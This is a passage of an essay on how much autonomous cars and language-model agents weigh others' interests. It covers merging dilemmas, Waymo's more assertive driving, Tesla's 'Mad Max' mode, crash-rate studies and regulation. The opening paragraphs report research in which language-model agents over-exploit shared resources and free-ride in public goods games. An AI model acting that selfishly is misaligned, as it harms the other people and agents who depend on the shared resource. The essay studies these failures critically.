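Developers can test language models on these dilemmas without training an angle into them, by describing a shared resource and letting them decide how much to take. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, a test from 2024, and later experiments found that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where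 each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everybody. These failures suggest that greater ability alone doesn't produce concern for a group, though developers have since replaced the models of 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may not fail in the same way.

A model that takes too much of a shared resource may be selfish, or it may have misjudged how fast the resource grows or what the others will do. The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer a driver's concern for others from a merge. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate preferences from mistakes. A model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt tells it the partner's rule, so a wrong guess about the partner can't easily explain its choice. The researchers also vary the payoffs so that the most profitable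 action is sometimes not the most equal one.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) argues that earlier two-player studies fall far short of representing a society. It uses more than 200 agents to examine how they weigh their own interests against the group's.

### When others know that the car will give way

A considerate agent responds to other people's losses, which gives those people a reason to put themselves where they would lose a lot. For example, a driver on a long ramp could immediately merge behind car 2 and its two followers, with a loss of 1. She could instead drive to the end of the ramp, where she loses nothing if car 2 yields and 5 if it doesn't.

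If car 2 is selfish, she merges early and the total loss is 1. If car 2 minimises the sum of everyone's losses, she drives to the end, because she knows car 2 will then choose a total loss of 4 over one of 5. Car 2 makes the best choice available at that moment, but its consideration for others has raised the total loss from 1 to 4. Car 2 and the cars behind it bear all of that loss, and she loses nothing. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

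Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt sustained cooperation only when nearly everyone in the group felt it. Exploitation can also spread if agents imitate success. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes language-model agents that adopt the strategies of peers with higher payoffs. In such a group, consideration will tend to die out if considerate agents earn less, unless something such as punishment lowers the payoff from selfishness.

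One reply is reciprocity, in which car 2 refuses some of the drivers who arrive at the end of the ramp. If it refuses slightly more than one in five, going there has an expected loss of more than 1, and merging early becomes better. But car 2 will also refuse some drivers who had no earlier gap. The average total loss for all drivers without an earlier gap rises from 4 to about 4.2, while each opportunist who merges early instead reduces the total loss by 3. With these numbers, the policy is worthwhile if more than about 6 per cent of late arrivals would otherwise be opportunists.

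But a car that recalculates the best action at every step can't carry out this policy, because once a driver has reached the end of the ramp, yielding always has the lower total. The car needs a rule it will follow even when breaking it would do more good on that occasion. People who punish others at their own expense, without expecting to gain from it, show what behavioural economists call *strong reciprocity*, and the envious agents in Harvest did something similar with their fines. For a car, such a rule also has to be safe. A driver who brakes hard to teach somebody a lesson endangers everyone behind, whereas declining to open a gap is much milder.

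Reciprocity is easier between agents that meet again. Mohamed and colleagues gave their agents a record of how well each had done in earlier rounds, and gave less weight to the gains of any agent that had been ahead. The agents in Escape Room then shared the unpleasant job of pulling the lever, which the same agents had always done before. Cars that have never met have no such record, but car 2 may be able to see that a driver has just passed a safe gap, though it would still have to guess whether she ignored the gap or failed to notice it.

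## Should autonomous cars drive as people do?

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much weight drivers give to one another, designers would still have to decide whether an autonomous car should use the same weight. Sun and colleagues made their model drive more like people by including courtesy, but they doubt that a car should optimise the cost function that inverse reinforcement learning infers from drivers.

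The reasons for matching people are mostly practical. A car that drives like everyone else is more predictable, as Schwarting and colleagues argued, and less likely to hold up traffic. Other drivers may also accept it more readily. Dong and colleagues take socially compliant driving to include following local driving culture and informal rules as well as the traffic code. They interviewed experts informally, proposed a framework for developing such cars, and surveyed researchers, technicians and policymakers around the world about it. The respondents affirmed that the framework was important. Their answers are evidence of support for the general aim, but they don't settle how considerate a car should be, or what it should do when an informal rule conflicts with a written one.

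Such conflicts are common because people speed, follow too closely and push in front of drivers who seem likely to back down. A car that learns from them may pick up these habits. Landolfi and Dragan's conforming car, for example, drove above the speed limit because the cars around it did.

A company's choices about how its cars drive also affect far more people than any one human driver's. If its cars cover 220 million miles and meet a merging driver every ten miles, a single setting applies to 22 million merges. When one person drives inconsiderately, the next driver may be kinder. But a company can correct its whole fleet with one software update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

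"Drive as people do" has more than one meaning. If people yield in 45 per cent of merges, a car that always copies the more common choice will never yield. The car could instead match the 45 per cent rate, but it may then treat two drivers in the same position differently for no reason.

Designers can copy some human driving habits and not others. Matching people matters most when another driver has to guess what the car will do next, as at a four-way stop. It matters less when the difference is easy to understand, such as leaving a larger gap behind the car ahead. Speed is a harder case, since a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it may force them to overtake.

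### Different roundabouts, different drivers

A designer who wants a car to drive as people do also has to decide which people it should match. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) estimated drivers' motives at two roundabouts in the United States and one in Germany. The model has three motives. Egoism covers a driver's own efficiency, comfort and safety. Courtesy means leaving the other driver free to do what she would have done if the first car had not been there. Confidence means preferring situations in which the other driver's next move is easy to predict, even if that requires restricting the other driver's options.

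The table shows how much of the time each motive dominated among drivers entering the roundabouts.

| Roundabout | Pairs of cars | Egoism | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, stop signs | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| US, yield signs | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to culture. That may be right, but each row comes from a single roundabout, and the two American roundabouts differ as much from each other as the American and German roundabouts with yield signs do. Junction shape or traffic volume could explain part of either difference. Stop signs also require drivers to stop, so some of the apparent courtesy in the first row may only be compliance with the sign. Drivers already inside the roundabouts, who had priority, behaved similarly in the two countries.

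If the differences are real, a car that drives as people do would have to be less courteous in some places than in others. A human visitor might adapt the same way. But it would be strange to tell a German cyclist that a car gives her less room because local drivers do.

In the same study, a simulated car programmed to consider only courtesy did better than one programmed to consider only its own interests. It kept 10.3 metres from the other car on average instead of 8.7, and the encounters took 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. If the courteous car was already ahead, it sped up instead of slowing down, to leave more room behind it. The result suggests that a car can be more considerate than the average driver without holding up traffic, but it may not hold on a real road, because the other car was given the courteous car's exact plan, which no human driver would have.

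### The car that people want others to buy

Researchers can ask people how cars should behave rather than infer their values from their driving habits. The best-known surveys concern crashes in which somebody must die. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 US residents. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

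Participants were reluctant, however, to buy such a car themselves. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use by others and 33 for purchase.

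Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would prefer other people to own the cars that minimise deaths. A government could require all cars to minimise deaths, but most participants disliked that idea. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warn that the regulation could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that prevent many ordinary crashes.

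These were early reactions to an imaginary product, from participants who earned 25 cents each and did not necessarily represent the US population. The scenarios also left out uncertainty about who would die. In a real emergency, it will rarely be clear that swerving would kill exactly one person and save ten.

Merging is a similar problem with much lower stakes. As the first section showed, each driver does better over a year by always holding, but everyone is worse off if they all do. An owner who could choose *w* might want a low value for her own car and a high one for everybody else's. The surveys don't show that she would, since someone who won't risk a child's life may still accept a two-second delay.

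### Waymo's cars become less polite

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes this choice for its passengers. For years its cars in San Francisco were very deferential. If one reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it let the other car go first. Bindley (2025) reported that this had changed in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand its service in such a busy city.

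The people Bindley interviewed had noticed the change in how Waymo's cars drive. One regular passenger used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now found that the cars manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver. A pedestrian said that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, which sometimes conflict. For example, a car behind a stopped delivery truck must either obstruct traffic or cross a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human driver would.

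Some of these changes make the cars easier to share the road with. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley explains that when two drivers reach a stop at the same time, the more assertive one usually goes first. A car that never goes first leaves the other driver guessing why it is waiting and delays everyone behind it. In WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, an engineering professor describes a Waymo that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and the company says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable.

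That argument is much weaker for the pedestrian, who isn't waiting to find out who goes first. A car that accelerates just behind him startles him to save perhaps a second. A company could make its cars decisive at junctions and still have them wait at crosswalks until pedestrians are well clear. The incidents are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the cars behave this way or whether Waymo intended it.

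In June 2026, a Los Angeles Times columnist described the change from a passenger's perspective. Her Waymo nudged its way into bumper-to-bumper traffic in Venice Beach to turn left, and other drivers gave her nasty looks. She thought this was rude, but not her fault. A human driver who pushes in has to face the people she inconvenienced, and may feel embarrassed enough to wait next time. With a robotaxi, the passenger feels no responsibility and the company's employees aren't there to see the looks.

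### Tesla lets the driver choose

Tesla gives more of the choice to the person in the car. Its Full Self-Driving system, which a human must supervise, offers several driving styles. In October 2025 the company added one called Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla's description of it as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry style. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, Tesla had tested a mode with the same name in 2018 and removed it after a public outcry.

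Drivers reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, asked Tesla for information. The agency also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic law (Claims Journal, 2025). Whether a company should offer a driving style that makes breaking the law more likely is a separate question. Making the person behind the wheel responsible for obeying the law also doesn't help another driver who has to brake because a Tesla changed lanes legally but inconsiderately.

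NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation of Full Self-Driving that month, covering 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in December, concerns cars that ran red lights, entered opposing lanes, used the wrong lane at junctions or violated signals at railroad crossings. The agency had received 62 complaints and identified 18 other reports. In the letter, it asks about every version of the system and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The letter doesn't mention the driving styles or list speeding or cutting in among the violations.

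Tesla's menu resembles the dial that reward conditioning offers, except that the customer sets it. Its main advantage is that it lets people choose how they like to travel. But a style that changes lanes more often also affects people who didn't choose it. Adjusting the seat or the music affects almost nobody else, so a passenger's right to do that is a poor argument for letting her decide how closely the car cuts in front of others.

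### What crash rates leave out

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do is now quite strong. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared highly automated vehicles with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. The comparison is difficult because companies must report minor incidents that most people would never report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

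This is a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and 35 in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample there was small. Waymo's cars also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The study period ended before Bindley reported on the more assertive driving, so these figures can't show whether that change was safe. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers 220 million miles up to March 2026 and reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have. Waymo had earlier given Bindley a figure of 91 per cent. The higher figure is mildly reassuring, but both are Waymo's own and combine several years of driving, so a recent decline in safety might barely affect them.

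People disagree about whether beating human drivers is good enough. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) complains instead that "safer than humans" is still an unlivable standard. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, points out that the IIHS comparison includes people who drive very badly, and that many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professionals or with people who are driving well.

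None of these crash rates measures how considerately a car drives. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a car drives about 780,000 miles for each crash. If it meets a merging driver every ten miles, it meets about 78,000 between crashes. It could let in all of them or none and have the same crash rate, as long as the drivers it refused waited safely. If it cut in so sharply that the driver behind braked and a third car hit her, the crash might not count against it, because it was not one of the cars that collided.

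Autonomous cars can harm people without crashing. A Waymo that Domonoske had ordered in Los Angeles stopped for about four minutes in the middle of an intersection where construction workers were trying to get a large truck through. A worker shouted and waved at it. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader describes cars that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. The cars may also disturb people who aren't on the road. The Los Angeles Times columnist reports that Santa Monica residents living near two charging lots complained of constant beeping and humming as Waymos came in to charge. The city demanded that the lots restrict their hours, Waymo sued, and the city sued back.

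Complaints can't replace crash rates, because people remember a blocked intersection and forget the cars that passed through without trouble. A better measure would record what happens in ordinary encounters. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) partly does this by grading a car's safety margins, from "Ultra-Conservative" to "Aggressive", separately from its collisions. In one test, a driving system called Universe crashed in 6 of 216 runs. Of the other 210, which a collision count would treat alike, 51 per cent had a gap of at least five seconds between one road user leaving the shared space and the other reaching it, and 28 per cent had a gap of under one second. A long gap isn't always considerate, since the car may have achieved it by making everyone wait.

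### A careful and competent driver

Waymo's standard is a careful and competent driver, rather than an average or perfect one. Waymo (2026) describes the Reference Driver, or ReD, a computer model developed with Delft University of Technology to represent how such a driver would try to avoid a crash. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an unimpaired driver watching the danger would react, while ReD also models what the driver does next.

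The model relies on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver has beliefs about what other road users will do and updates those beliefs as they move. Surprise builds up if their behaviour doesn't fit. The driver then brakes, swerves or does both, while still uncertain about their intentions. The driver can also slow down early to avoid getting into danger. Because the model runs automatically, Waymo can use it on thousands of simulated conflicts and compare the results with those of its own cars.

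Suppose an autonomous car is held to the standard of a careful human driver. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop once the brakes are on. Including the distance covered before braking, a distracted driver who takes 2 seconds to react needs 65 metres, a careful driver who takes 1 second needs 45, and a machine that takes 0.2 seconds needs 29. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, the careful driver stops and the distracted one doesn't, so an autonomous car that hits it fails the standard. If the obstacle appears 35 metres ahead, the careful driver hits it too, so an autonomous car that hits it meets the standard, even though a machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds would have stopped.

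This is a sensible way to learn from people without copying their lapses, and it resembles the duty of reasonable care that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to turn into formulas. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as careful and competent, and here Waymo helped define the standard it applies to its own cars. Waymo has published the research code under a non-commercial licence, so others can at least examine its choices, and it says it is working with regulators and standards organisations to build agreement on such models.

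ReD is a benchmark for avoiding collisions, not for courtesy. Waymo says the approach could extend to other interactions between road users. A model of a considerate driver would be useful, but it would be harder to agree on. Nearly everyone thinks a careful driver avoids a crash if she can, while reasonable people disagree about whether a considerate driver gives up two seconds to save a stranger five. Training the model only on the most considerate drivers would not be enough either. In Yang and colleagues' crossing game, a network trained only on the best games did worse than networks trained on a wider range.

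### Who sets the weights

Bonnefon and colleagues name consumers, manufacturers and governments as the groups that could decide how cars handle ethical dilemmas. Their list leaves out people who neither buy the cars nor ride in them, such as pedestrians, although governments may act on their behalf.

Letting passengers, companies or regulators decide has drawbacks in each case. Passengers gain when their car pushes in, and the harm falls on others. They may also not be responsible for the result. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a manufacturer's program is to blame for the harm it does. Companies understand their own systems best, but they need to please customers. When Waymo made its cars more assertive, pedestrians in San Francisco had to find out from the way the cars behaved. Regulators can protect people outside the car, but they would need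 a rule they can check cars against.

A regulator could, for instance, require every car to give other people's losses a weight of at least 0.5. Even a car in its most hurried style would then yield in the original merge. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a company could nominally comply by assuming that the other driver loses very little, and a neural network may contain no number that corresponds to *w*. It would be easier to test and limit how cars behave, including how hard they make other drivers brake and how long they block a junction. Companies and passengers could still choose a style within those limits.

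The US reporting rules that IIHS describes fall far short of this. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report crashes since 2014, and NHTSA has had a similar national requirement since 2021. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the others don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion. The rules also cover only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that blocks an intersection for four minutes without hitting anything.

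When Bindley wrote in December 2025, California police couldn't ticket a car with no driver, although the law was due to change. The officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno spoke to an apologetic employee through the car's loudspeaker. Local governments also have little control over the cars. After a Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, a county supervisor proposed a non-binding resolution calling for counties, rather than the state, to regulate autonomous vehicles, but it failed.
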